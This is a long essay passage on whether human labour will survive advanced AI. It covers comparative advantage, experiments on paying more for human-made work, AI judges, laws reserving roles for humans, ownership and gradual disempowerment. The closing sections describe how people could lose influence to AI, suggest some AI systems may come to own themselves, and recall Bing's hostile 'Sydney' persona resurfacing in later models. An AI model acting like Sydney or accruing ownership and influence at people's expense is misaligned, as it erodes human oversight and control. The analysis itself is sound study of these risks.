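Horses had stayed in demand through earlier inventions. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, but canals increased trade so much that horses were still needed. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business but created more local haulage to and from the stations. In England, the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone writing in 1900 could have pointed to a century of machines that had created more work for horses. People who expect human work to survive AI because it survived earlier machines are relying on the same kind of evidence.

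Many economists reject the comparison between people and horses. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines were near-perfect substitutes for horses, better by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI's lead over people will vary greatly from task to task. That variation makes trade worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that people can earn a living. In the ploughing example, the tractor's lead also varies, and the farmer still has to give up the horse if its work is worth less than it costs to keep.

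Tabarrok's stronger point is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors. If a better kitchen let the cook make six meals an hour instead of two, the highest wage she could earn would triple, as long as the kitchen didn't help the AI as much. He admits that his argument is "not a mathematical deduction" and that the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

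Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, replies that horses had essentially one job, while people work in almost every part of the economy. Demand for human labour would vanish only if every dollar spent went to something that no person had helped to make, move or sell. If AI took over 85 per cent of the economy, and labour accounted for at least 30 per cent of the value of the rest, workers would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of all income (0.15 × 0.30).

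That is a good argument against work disappearing completely, but horses did not disappear completely from farms either. By Albrecht's own figures, American farms still had about three million horses and mules in 1960. A fall on that scale would be a disaster for people. Albrecht also accepts that AI would take all the work if it were a perfect substitute for people and cheaper. His remaining 15 per cent depends largely on people continuing to want human services, which is a separate argument from comparative advantage.

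### Replacing a worker instead of trading with one

In Ricardo's example, both men already exist, and neither can replace the other with a copy of himself. An owner of AI may be able to replace human workers with more AI. Newman asks Smith why a ruler of the whole planet who cared only about output would spend resources on food and housing for slow workers instead of on more chip factories.

Suppose a cook makes two meals an hour and an AI makes twenty. Supporting the cook takes $5 worth of food, housing and energy for each hour she works, while AI time costs $1 an hour. The same $5 would buy five hours of AI time, enough to make a hundred meals. Trading with the cook is better than leaving her idle, but replacing her produces far more. The theorem of comparative advantage covers only the choice between trading and not trading, and assumes both producers are there either way.

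Ricardo knew that his result depended on capital not moving freely between countries. It moves easily between the provinces of one country, he observed, but much less easily across borders. He wrote that if English capital and labour could move freely to Portugal, it would be best for England's capitalists and for consumers in both countries to make both the wine and the cloth there. With AI, employers can very easily move money from wages to chips.

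Smith concedes that comparative advantage protects workers only if something prevents owners from using the resources that support people for more AI. He and Newman end up agreeing on most points. People should have plenty of work if nature or the law limits the amount of AI. If neither does, governments could share out the wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone a dividend. Without such limits or redistribution, many people could become destitute. Smith adds that this danger arises only if AI can replace every human skill. Newman doubts that any natural limit will be strict enough.

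An important difference between a worker and a horse is that nobody owns the worker. A farmer can sell a horse that costs more than it earns, but an employer can only stop paying a worker. If she owns a house and some land, she can still grow food and trade with her neighbours, however little AI's owners want from her. If she owns nothing, she is in much the same position as the horse, because her wage has to cover everything she needs.

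### A gain from trade and a living wage

According to the theorem of comparative advantage, two producers can both gain from trading with each other if their opportunity costs differ and the costs of trading are small enough. The theorem doesn't determine how large the gain will be or how they will share it, so a worker whose income rises from nothing to 10 cents an hour still counts as having gained.

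Imas and colleagues' model shows that people can keep their jobs as AI improves and still lose most of their pay. Its economy has twelve specialists (six coders and six writers) and two people who are good at coordinating others. A copy of the AI costs 1 unit to run, and a person who doesn't work gets 0.25. Before AI arrives, each specialist earns 4.15. When AI reaches the average human level, everyone keeps a job, but specialists' pay falls to 2.90. When AI becomes better than every human at both coding and writing, though not yet at coordinating large firms, the specialists still have work but earn only 0.39.

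Finally, AI surpasses people at coordination too. The specialists stay employed because of comparative advantage, but the coordinators lose their jobs. Imas and colleagues say that this describes only the threshold of superintelligence, and that they have not studied what happens as AI improves further.

The result also depends on what people need to earn. In another version, people won't work for less than 1 unit, which is also what a copy of the AI costs. As AI gets better at coordination, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and then all twelve lose their jobs at once. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this example high employment today doesn't necessarily mean that wages or jobs are safe.

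*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that much of the disagreement about comparative advantage comes from treating a claim about production as a claim about welfare. To estimate what people would earn, economists need to model how much compute there will be and what people will want to buy. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), wages in Restrepo's model approach the cost of the compute that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that wages could fall below what a person needs to stay alive.

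## The case that people will prefer other people

A cook who relies on comparative advantage sells the same meals as a machine, so she earns less whenever the machine gets cheaper. She is better off if her customers want a person to cook for them. A diner who would pay $3 more for her meal than for an identical one from a machine might still pay an extra $3 when the machine's meals cost almost nothing.

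This kind of advantage could survive even if machines outperformed people at everything, because the person is part of what the customer buys. The definition of HLMI allows for it by excluding any advantage that comes simply from being human. But the diner's $3 has to cover the cook's wage, and the diner may change his mind if the machine's food tastes much better. The disagreement is therefore about how much more people will pay for a human, for which kinds of work, and for how long.

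### Art, chess and sympathy

Susskind calls such tastes preference limits on automation, and gives aesthetic, achievement and empathy reasons for them. The aesthetic reason applies when people find something more beautiful because of how a person made it. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel marvel at the ceiling and at the fact that a man painted it. The physicist Leonard Susskind (no relation) finds Einstein's general theory of relativity beautiful partly because Einstein began with something a child could understand, the pressure you feel under your feet in an accelerating lift. People buy hand-tailored suits and hand-brewed coffee for the same reason.

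People also enjoy watching someone reach the limits of human ability. After Deep Blue beat him, Kasparov wondered whether there would still be tournaments, sponsors or even players once the best chess player was a machine. By the end of 2022, programs had been far stronger than any human for years, yet chess was reportedly more popular than at any time since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky for the world title in 1972.

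Chess is good evidence that people can still want to watch humans compete after machines have surpassed them, but it is a poor guide to how many people could make a living this way. Most spectators want to watch the few strongest players, and a single broadcast can reach every spectator, so even a huge demand for human achievement could be met by very few people.

Empathy could support far more work, since a nurse or a teacher can attend to only a few people at a time. People may also want a priest or a therapist who feels for them, which no machine is known to do. Susskind warns, though, that people often overestimate how much they value this kind of contact. Many customers gave up the friendly attention of cashiers and accountants for self-service checkouts and tax software because they only wanted the groceries or the tax return. Some people turn to chatbots such as Replika and Character.ai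 for company. That doesn't prove they would choose a chatbot over a friend who was free to talk, since chatbots are cheap and available at any time.

### Experiments on exclusivity

The economist Alex Imas, who now works at Google DeepMind, has tried to measure part of what a human maker adds to a product's value. He starts from the pleasure of having something that other people want and can't get. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) tested for it in four experiments with real money. In the first, each participant had $15 and wrote down the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. The experimenter then drew a random price, and everyone who had offered more bought a shirt at that price, so nobody could gain by misstating what the shirt was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar a few people from buying.

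| Study | Participants | Who could not buy | Effect on the others' offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. T-shirts for sale | 118 | one to three people per group, chosen by die | median rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| 2. Auction of one T-shirt | 274 | one to three people per group, chosen by die | average bid rose by 78 cents |
| 3. Art print | 446 | up to three others, depending on coin flips | average rose by 68 cents with three flips instead of one |
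| 4. Art print | 100 | 40 of the 100, chosen at random | median rose from $4 to $6 |

(The figure for the third study comes from participants who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did.)

Because the exclusion was random, participants had no reason to take it as a sign of quality. In the third study, knowing that the others wanted the print no more than they did made no significant difference. Participants seem to have enjoyed owning something that other people wanted and could not have, though not all of them did. In each of the last two studies, about half offered more when others might miss out, and about a fifth offered less.

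In *What will be scarce?*, an essay on what work might survive AI, Imas reports that willingness to pay "roughly doubled" in these experiments. The median did roughly double in the first study, but the average rose by nearly 50 per cent. He also writes that the median nearly doubled again in the experiment that traced out demand curves, but according to the paper it rose from $4 to $6, an increase of 50 per cent. The effect is still large, though smaller than the essay suggests.

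In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints after reading how much AI had been involved in making them. According to Imas, being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of human-made work by 44 per cent but that of AI-generated work by only 21 per cent. He thinks people assume AI could always make another, whatever the seller says about the number of copies.

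Imas described the result differently on Patel's podcast, where he compared a single print with an edition of 500. The human-made print lost much of its value in the larger edition, but for the AI print, he said, "there's no difference". Both accounts could be right if the 21 per cent was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In both, exclusivity adds more to human work than to AI work, and until the details are clear it is safer to rely on the smaller gap, 44 per cent against 21.

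If human work loses much of its extra value when it is one of 500 copies, people who sell their work in bulk can't expect much help from buyers' preference for human work. That would hurt an illustrator whose drawing appears on ten thousand mugs, but not a tutor who gives each hour of her attention to one pupil. The result therefore looks more promising for personal services than for art, but the experiments used T-shirts and prints, which are very different from services such as nursing.

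### When buyers choose the machine

A simpler way to test for a preference for humans is to change only the label on a work. Columbia Business School describes six experiments of this kind, run between 2017 and 2023 with 2,965 people. Participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made, and the gap disappeared when there were no labels. Art labelled as a joint effort fell in between. The school concludes that artists could charge more by stressing that they don't use AI.

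The bias may be more a liking for people than a dislike of machines. MIT Sloan reports on a 2023 study in which people rated content more highly when they knew a human had made it, but did not rate AI content lower when they knew AI had made it.

People care less about whether a human made something when they spend their own money. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. Partway through, participants could give up some of their pay for the study to read the rest. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), those who thought AI had written the story found it less authentic and less evocative but would pay just as much to finish it, even though 40 per cent of participants had said they would pay less for AI-generated work.

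The most difficult result for Imas's side comes from *Creative destruction* (2026), which reports on an experimental market where people and AI designed competing games. Buyers were willing to pay more for the AI's games, even when the experimenters made it very clear that no human had been involved. It also made no difference whether buyers knew that their money would go to the human designer. This is a more useful test than the label experiments, which held quality constant, because the AI's games were better, as they would be after HLMI. However, players never meet a game's designer, so the market tested whether buyers prefer games made by humans, not whether they value human company.

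After an online image marketplace began admitting AI-generated pictures, its sales rose but human creators did worse, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Samuel Goldberg, one of the researchers who studied the marketplace, concludes that the AI pictures are substitutes for the human ones.

Some collectors seek out art made with AI. The 2025 auction *Augmented Intelligence* brought in $728,784, according to *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025), and the most expensive lot, by the artist Refik Anadol, sold for $277,200. A robot's portrait of Alan Turing sold for $1.08 million. These buyers didn't require work made by a human hand, but they still cared who was behind it. Many of the artists in the auction were already well known, and a portrait by a robot is a novelty that will fade as such portraits become common.

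The experiments suggest that people will pay extra for a human maker when they buy art as a unique object, but little or nothing extra when they buy something to read, play or use as an illustration. There is much less evidence on in-person services, which Imas cares about most.

### Imitation

Buyers can pay more for human work only if they can tell which work is human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people looked at pictures, guessed whether a human or AI had made each one, and named a favourite. The set contained 24 human works, from fifteenth-century panels to modern digital illustrations, and 26 made by AI. The two most common favourites were both made by AI, and even the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI-made favourites. People tended to believe that a human had made their favourite, whether or not this was true.

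It is unclear whether believing that a person painted a picture makes people enjoy it more, or whether enjoying a picture makes them assume that something so good must be human. Either way, even if buyers sincerely prefer human art, the owner of a machine can collect the premium they meant for painters by selling a generated picture as handmade, as long as nobody can tell.

Human sellers can respond by proving where their work came from, and Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs he expects to emerge. Chess organisers already run a similar check, searching players for hidden devices, because spectators would lose interest in a match between two people secretly relaying a computer's moves. Fraud is hardest in person, where a customer can see the barista, whereas someone who exchanges messages with a therapist has to trust that the therapist is the one typing. Over the next hundred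 years, even meeting someone in person might stop being proof that they are human, if engineers learned to build lifelike enough robots and the law allowed owners to pass them off as people.

### Richer customers and human services

Imas bases his argument on what people buy as they get richer, and he doesn't think the case depends on art. As AI makes everything else cheap, he expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, which covers goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them.

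Something like this happened to farming, which became a smaller part of the economy because it became so productive. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2 per cent do today. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and later on services.

Economists distinguish two causes of such shifts. One is a change in relative prices. A barber takes about as long to cut hair as he did a century ago, but his wages have to keep up with those in industries where output per worker has soared, or he would leave. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to shirts, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease, and they take up more of people's spending if people keep getting them. The other cause is the income effect. Even if relative prices stayed the same, people with more money would want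 a different mix of things.

Suppose a family spends $800 a week on goods and $200 on services that people provide. AI then halves the price of the goods, so the family can buy the same goods and have $400 to spare. If it spends $300 of that on music lessons, meals out and a carer for a grandmother, the share of its budget that goes to services provided by people rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

Whether real families would do this depends largely on the income effect. Imas cites a 2021 paper by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimate that income effects account for over 75 per cent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services, and relative prices for most of the rest. He also cites a 2022 American survey in which the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth. The ratio was larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment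 and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households devote a larger share of their spending to things that take a lot of labour to produce.

Imas thinks this demand will be hard to satisfy because much of it depends on how people compare themselves with others. A person can have enough bread, but someone who wants what his neighbours can't have will want something new as soon as they get it too. The experiments on exclusion bear on this part of his argument.

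In the *Fortune* article *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Imas calls artists and performers "red herrings". He has in mind nurses, teachers, childcare workers and baristas, whose sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Many of these jobs would change. For example, a doctor now spends much of her day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies, which AI could take over. If patients would pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person who then helps them cope with it, that part of the job would remain and become most of her work.

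His favourite example is Starbucks, which spent years automating its coffee shops before deciding that this had been a mistake and hiring more baristas per shop. The case is suggestive but mixed, because the chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats, and only the notes require a person.

Imas claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of a rich economy, and that the labour share therefore won't fall to zero. He thinks it may well fall, though. Land, energy and compute could absorb a great deal of income. He is more worried about poorer countries, which have grown by making goods for richer ones, and about the pace of change, since workers need time to move. The family in the example also kept its $1,000 a week. If it had earned that money in a factory that AI took over, it could not have afforded music lessons, even with cheaper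 goods.

### Goods that nobody has invented yet

Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, takes Imas's argument seriously but thinks it leaves out the invention of new goods. On Patel's podcast he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict how people would spend their money in a much richer world. The Mongolian knows about horses, yoghurt, yurts and singers. He might reason that people can use only so many horses and eat only so much yoghurt, so once these are plentiful they will spend nearly everything on singers. But people invented cars, phones and thousands of other things to buy, and the share of spending that goes to singers stayed negligible.

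Trammell develops the point in a written reply to Imas's essay. The rich spend more than the poor on human performers, and probably have since the Dark Ages. Yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, still spend almost nothing on performers. Comparing rich and poor households in the same year shows how people spend extra money on existing goods, but not how they will spend it once there are new ones. Imas looks to today's billionaires for clues about future consumers. Trammell replies that this is like predicting the budget of an American on $40,000 by studying someone in medieval England with forty times the average income.

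Trammell accepts Comin and colleagues' finding that people buy different things as they grow richer. But the shift they measured was towards services in general, including many that machines can deliver, so it doesn't show that the next shift will favour human labour. This weakens the support that Imas gets from the 75 per cent estimate.

Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector consists mostly of care, teaching and hospitality, which are already large. He also argues that industry put many craftsmen out of work at a time when most households were short of money and a cheap machine-made shirt was a great relief. He expects people to choose human work again once goods are cheap enough.

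His first reply is fair, but the growth of care and teaching is weaker evidence than it looks. Families who hired nurses and teachers had no machine that could do the job, so we can't tell from their spending whether they wanted a human or just the service. We also haven't yet seen what happens when people drop out of an industry's production altogether. Trammell points out that about half of the value of American computers and electronics still goes to labour, counting the whole supply chain.

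Imas and Trammell agree that the outcome depends on whether people tire of machine-made goods. Imas concedes that if AI keeps inventing new things to buy fast enough, and human services see no comparable innovation, labour's share of income goes to zero. Trammell expects roughly that but says it could go either way. If people tired of machine-made goods quickly, the value of an additional one would fall faster than their quantity rose, and most spending could end up going to humans even if machine products were abundant.

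### An economy that buys nothing from people

Patel raises a different objection. He imagines machines that build factories, do research and supply one another. People would still pay each other for haircuts and ballet, but they would also buy goods from the machines, which would buy nothing from people. In his words, "The machines don't care about getting the human barista to make them a coffee." Human services would then become a shrinking share of the economy, even if people loved them as much as ever.

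The money that people spend on machine goods could come back to them as dividends, if they own the machines. What matters then is how much of it the owners spend on themselves and how much they put into more machines. Today an investor who builds a factory has to hire people. In a fully automated economy only her personal spending would create work for them, so, leaving government aside:

human services' share of the economy = share of income that people spend × share of that spending that goes to human services

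If people spend 80 per cent of all income and 40 per cent of that goes to human services, the human share is 32 per cent. Suppose AI makes people so rich that 60 per cent of their spending goes to human services, just as Imas hopes, but owners reinvest so much that people spend only 20 per cent of all income. The human share is then 12 per cent. (A small share of a vastly larger economy could still be a lot of money, which is a question about wages.)

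Patel thinks the richest people already behave this way. Mark Zuckerberg may hire martial arts instructors, but he keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for data centres. Trammell adds that the effect would grow over time. People who never tire of accumulating capital save more than those who do, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth, and their habits would determine what the economy produces.

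Imas answers that few people want wealth for its own sake. Past industrialists accumulated fortunes partly to win admiration, and then built libraries. If machines became so plentiful that another one earned very little, the rich would also have less reason to reinvest. Patel and Trammell reply that great fortunes broke up in the past because their owners died and left them to heirs or foundations that spent them. Much longer lives, or trusts instructed to keep reinvesting, could prevent that. Imas grants that a few exceptional savers might be enough, and has no answer to that case.

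Patel himself points out that the number of machines alone would not prove him right. A world with trillions of robots could still spend more on podcasters than on robots. The number of transistors in the world has grown by a factor of trillions, but the economist Chad Jones calculates that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Each transistor became less valuable as their number grew. That may have begun to change with AI, since an H100, a chip widely used to run AI models, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since.

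### Whether the taste will last

All of this assumes that people will keep wanting other people. Susskind doubts that anyone's preference for a human is absolute. Most patients would presumably choose a machine's diagnosis over a human doctor's if it were much more likely to save their lives. He also thinks people might come to prefer machine-made art, out of awe at a system that could draw on all of human experience instead of one person's.

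*Scientific American* reports experiments in which people found AI art less morally acceptable after learning how it is made. Telling them about works that had been sold, exhibited or praised did not reverse this effect. Abel and Johnson think a backlash is possible, like the Arts and Crafts movement that followed industrialisation. They suggest the market might split, with some customers paying for the way a thing was made and others caring only about the product. Such a split would keep some craftspeople in business, though the Arts and Crafts movement didn't bring back the hand-loom weavers.

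Imas gives an evolutionary reason to think the preference will last. People who insist on human company are more likely to find partners and have children than people who are content with simulated company. Patel replied that this "depends on how the reproduction is happening". Even if reproduction stays as it is now, natural selection is too slow to matter much here, since a hundred years is only about four generations. Upbringing can change much faster, and a child who learned to read with a patient AI tutor may never feel that a lesson requires a person.

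### Data that would decide between them

Imas says economists don't yet have the data to choose between these futures. For a long list of services, he would like to know how much people would pay for a fully automated version, how much more they would pay for a human to do a particular part, and how big the price difference would have to be before they gave the human up. Such surveys could distinguish the jobs in which people value the human from those in which they only tolerate one. The 40 per cent who said they would pay less for an AI story showed that asking people isn't enough, so the surveys should require customers to pay the amounts they name.

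An experiment that meets this standard was in preparation in June 2026. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a plan to give British participants £12 each and let them bid in ten auctions for art prints or for mugs with a haiku on them. Some would know that all their items were by humans, and others that all were by AI. The researchers planned to use only pictures and poems whose origin people can't guess, and to match the human and AI items on how much people would pay for them unlabelled. The result should give a clean measure of how much the label "human" adds to what people will pay for such items, but it won't show how much they value care from a human when they are ill.

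Trammell's objection needs a different kind of evidence because, as Patel notes, nobody can survey customers about products that don't exist yet. Researchers could instead follow services for which a good machine version has been on sale for years, and check whether people spend a growing share of their income on the human version as they get richer and new machine products appear. A falling share would support Trammell. To test Patel's objection, they could track how much of their income the owners of AI companies spend on themselves and how much they reinvest. It will take longest to learn whether tastes will last, because children who grew up with AI tutors and companions must first reach the age when they spend their own money.

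## The case from responsibility, law and ownership

Some people think a person ought to make certain decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes and the defendant would be happy for it to decide. This view is firmer than a patient's preference for a human doctor, which may change once the machine is good enough. People may also keep an advantage by owning the machines, or through the law, which gives them votes and offices that no machine can hold.

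People could keep these advantages after HLMI without being good at anything, as long as others kept respecting the moral rules, rights and title deeds behind them. The main objection is that others would have less and less reason to do so.

### Why a person should decide

Susskind calls duties of this kind moral limits on automation. His examples include firing a weapon, passing a serious sentence and making a life-or-death medical decision. He argues that how long such a limit lasts depends on whether the reason for it concerns the outcome or the process. Someone who wants human judges because they convict fewer innocent people is concerned with the outcome, and should change her mind once machines convict fewer still. Greater accuracy doesn't address the objection of someone who thinks machines have no right to imprison anyone, because that objection is about the process.

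Most people probably care about both. Suppose human courts wrongly convict 20 of every 1,000 defendants, and a voter would accept ten extra wrongful convictions to keep a human judge. She would reject a machine that wrongly convicted 12, but accept one that wrongly convicted five. Susskind concludes that if outcomes count at all, a good enough machine must eventually win. That goes slightly too far, because a machine can't reduce wrongful convictions below zero. If human courts wrongly convicted only eight in 1,000, she would still keep the human judge even if the machine made no mistakes.

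In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) uses a proposal to replace appeal judges with AI to make a detailed argument about process. The proposal has attractions. Courts have a backlog of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Human judges are also inconsistent. Of two American asylum judges with randomly assigned cases, one admitted 5 per cent of applicants and the other 88 per cent. The law professor Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges.

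Tasioulas replies that it also matters how a court reaches its decisions. Similarly, people choosing a spouse want to choose well, but they also want the choice to be their own. He thinks the law should respect people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them, which he calls rational autonomy. In his view, an AI judge would fall short of this even if its verdicts were correct.

One problem is that the losing side deserves to hear the legal reasons that actually produced the decision, and a machine may reach the right answer in some other way. For example, an image classifier that could tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the picture. The program Lex Machina predicts the results of patent cases from details such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a system like this decided a case and another program then wrote a legal justification, the justification would have played no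 part in the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi similarly argues that an AI could predict perfectly what a good judge would decide and still lack the kind of rationale that a valid judgment needs.

A human judge also commits herself to a decision and answers for it. The people who build and adopt an AI judge would be responsible for the system as a whole, but Tasioulas distinguishes this from one person answering to one defendant. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know that the human might make more errors. (Dhami herself prefers the algorithm.)

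Finally, Tasioulas values what he calls reciprocity. The defendant had to work out what the law required of her, and the judge now has to do the same. They do so as fellow human beings and usually as members of the same political community. A jury brings more of that community into the courtroom.

These reasons would not all hold up equally well against better machines.

| Reason for having a human judge | What a machine would need to undermine it |
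|---|---|
| Fewer wrong verdicts | greater accuracy |
| Genuine legal reasons | a way to decide by applying the law, and to show that it did |
| Someone who answers for the decision | the ability to make commitments and answer for them |
| A judge from the defendant's own community | membership of that community |

Tasioulas's concern about explanation looks weaker than his concern about answerability. Susskind points out that machines may come to explain themselves better than doctors, who fall back on instinct when pressed. The concern about answerability depends on Tasioulas's claim that AI lacks rational autonomy. He extends this claim to AGI, but only to a kind that pursues whatever goal people give it. A machine that could question its goals and commit to different ones would be a harder case. But no machine could become a member of a community through learning alone, because the existing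 members decide who belongs.

Tasioulas wants people to weigh the loss against gains in speed and consistency for each use of AI judges, and he does not think he has shown that courts should never use them. A Brazilian who has waited years for a hearing might reasonably prefer a machine's decision now to a human's much later.

Even if every court kept its human judges, they might end up deciding very little. Like the human partners in chess teams, a judge would have less reason to overrule an AI adviser as it improved. If she always followed its advice, she would only sign the judgment and take the blame. Tasioulas also worries that people who stop deciding real cases will lose the skill they need to check the AI.

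### Votes, offices and reserved roles

A moral argument protects a role only if laws or customs back it up, as they usually do for judges at present. *Commentary On John Tasioulas* (2024) describes a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decision-making, at least for now. The law also keeps people in work for more mundane reasons that have nothing to do with how well they perform. On Patel's podcast, Imas notes that clients want somebody to stand behind a lawyer's work and that licensing rules limit who may do it.

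The right to vote could be worth more than any of these jobs, because voters can use it to create other advantages. They could require a human teacher in every classroom, or tax the owners of AI and share out the money.

By late 2026 governments were discussing how to reserve certain powers for humans, but they had committed to very little. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Under the compact, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check their work.

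The call is not binding. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered to have a government institute test their models, but announced no law to make them cooperate. The one bill he promised to pass would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to improve their cyber security and report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it would not reserve any decision for a person. Even a binding compact might save few jobs, since a handful of people could control an AI that did everyone else's work.

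Nine days earlier, the 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that government experts will write a text in 2027 and 2028, but the countries put off deciding whether it will be binding. A campaign group counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to one, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia says existing law already covers these weapons. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate".

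The decision therefore commits governments to a drafting process but does not yet require any army to have a person approve an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

Such a rule is probably hardest to defend for weapons, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Trammell expects similar competition between political systems. He calls human-only roles such as judge, juror and legislator "transitional", because he thinks countries run by AI would be much more efficient and would tend to outcompete the rest. But the pressure would vary, and reserved roles should last longest where delay does the least harm. A rich country loses little if a jury takes a week to reach a verdict, but it could lose a city if its missile defences wait a minute for an officer.

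### Owning the machines

The owner of a machine receives the income it produces, whether or not she could do its job. About 60 per cent of American income has gone to workers for over a century, and most of the rest to the owners of land, buildings and companies. If AI did nearly all the work, owners could receive a growing share of income and live on it without working.

Suppose two sisters each earn $50,000 a year, and one also owns $500,000 in shares that pay her 4 per cent, or $20,000, a year. If both lose their jobs to AI, the sister with shares still has the $20,000, and perhaps much more if AI makes her companies more profitable, while the other has no income. Both are equally human and equally worse than AI at everything, so the first sister's protection comes from her shares.

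What people own also matters. If a few AI developers stayed well ahead, they could charge high prices and their shareholders would collect most of the gains. If many companies sold equally good AI, competition would push prices down, and more of the income would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as chips, power stations or land. Someone with a house and a pension would have a small stake in some of these assets, but many people would have none.

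Governments could pay everyone a regular income, but Imas worries that people who can't work would then depend on whoever was in power. He sees an advantage in universal basic capital, which would spread ownership more widely by giving everyone shares to hold like any other shareholder. Trammell suggests that a government could raise a broad tax, buy shares in AI companies and hand them out.

One difficulty is choosing the shares. Patel asks what would happen if everybody held Anthropic and it became worthless while some robotics company took over. A fund that bought a little of every company would reduce that risk, though it might miss private ones. Imas also notes that such a scheme would take time to pay out, so it wouldn't help someone who lost her job six months after it began. And if people could sell their shares, some would, and the most eager savers might still end up with most of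 the wealth.

Ownership need not stay with people either. Companies can already own property, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. The law could forbid this, but human owners would then keep their advantage over machines only while that law remained in force.

Even secure ownership doesn't guarantee lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Landowners can keep all their land and still gradually lose influence if the rest of the economy grows fast enough.

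Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, adds what he calls the problem of contribution. People now contribute to society's shared resources through their work and taxes, and without jobs many would have no obvious way to do so. This could affect people's self-respect and also whether governments continue to protect their rights.

### How people could lose influence to obedient machines

Kulveit and colleagues think firms and governments serve people fairly well today largely because these institutions need people. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by doing the work that factories, tax offices and armies can't run without. If AI can do that work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases may have less effect too. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment.

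This can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks, as each owner hands over a little more to AI to keep up with rivals. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, also made the case in the *Guardian*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises his worry as people "being quietly outcompeted" while AI companies focus on preventing a rogue takeover.

A company whose managers approve every large purchase will lose business to a rival whose AI decides better and in seconds, until it gives up the approvals or closes. Governments also make employing people more expensive through payroll taxes and safety rules, but have put few such burdens on AI. Expectations alone can speed up the replacement of workers. Duvenaud predicts that companies will freeze hiring because they expect better AI workers next year, and young people would then have less reason to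 train.

Losing wages would also reduce people's influence as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so companies now have a strong reason to find out what people want. That reason would be much weaker if most of the money came from other automated companies. People might still be richer than they are today, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They call it absolute if people can no longer afford necessities, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

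**States.** Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A ruler who wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to provide schools and political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

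Police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a perfectly obedient machine would not, so a government that relied on such machines would have less to fear from its own forces. If AI does as its owners ask, there will be no machine rebellion, but one of the oldest checks on a bad government will also be gone. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to draft the laws and even to find out what the law was.

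**Culture.** Customs and beliefs have needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could sustain a harmful belief with few human believers, and could find more persuasive versions faster than people learned to resist them. An early and mostly harmless example was Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote so much about Sydney that their writing entered the training data of later models, and some of those models easily adopt the character.

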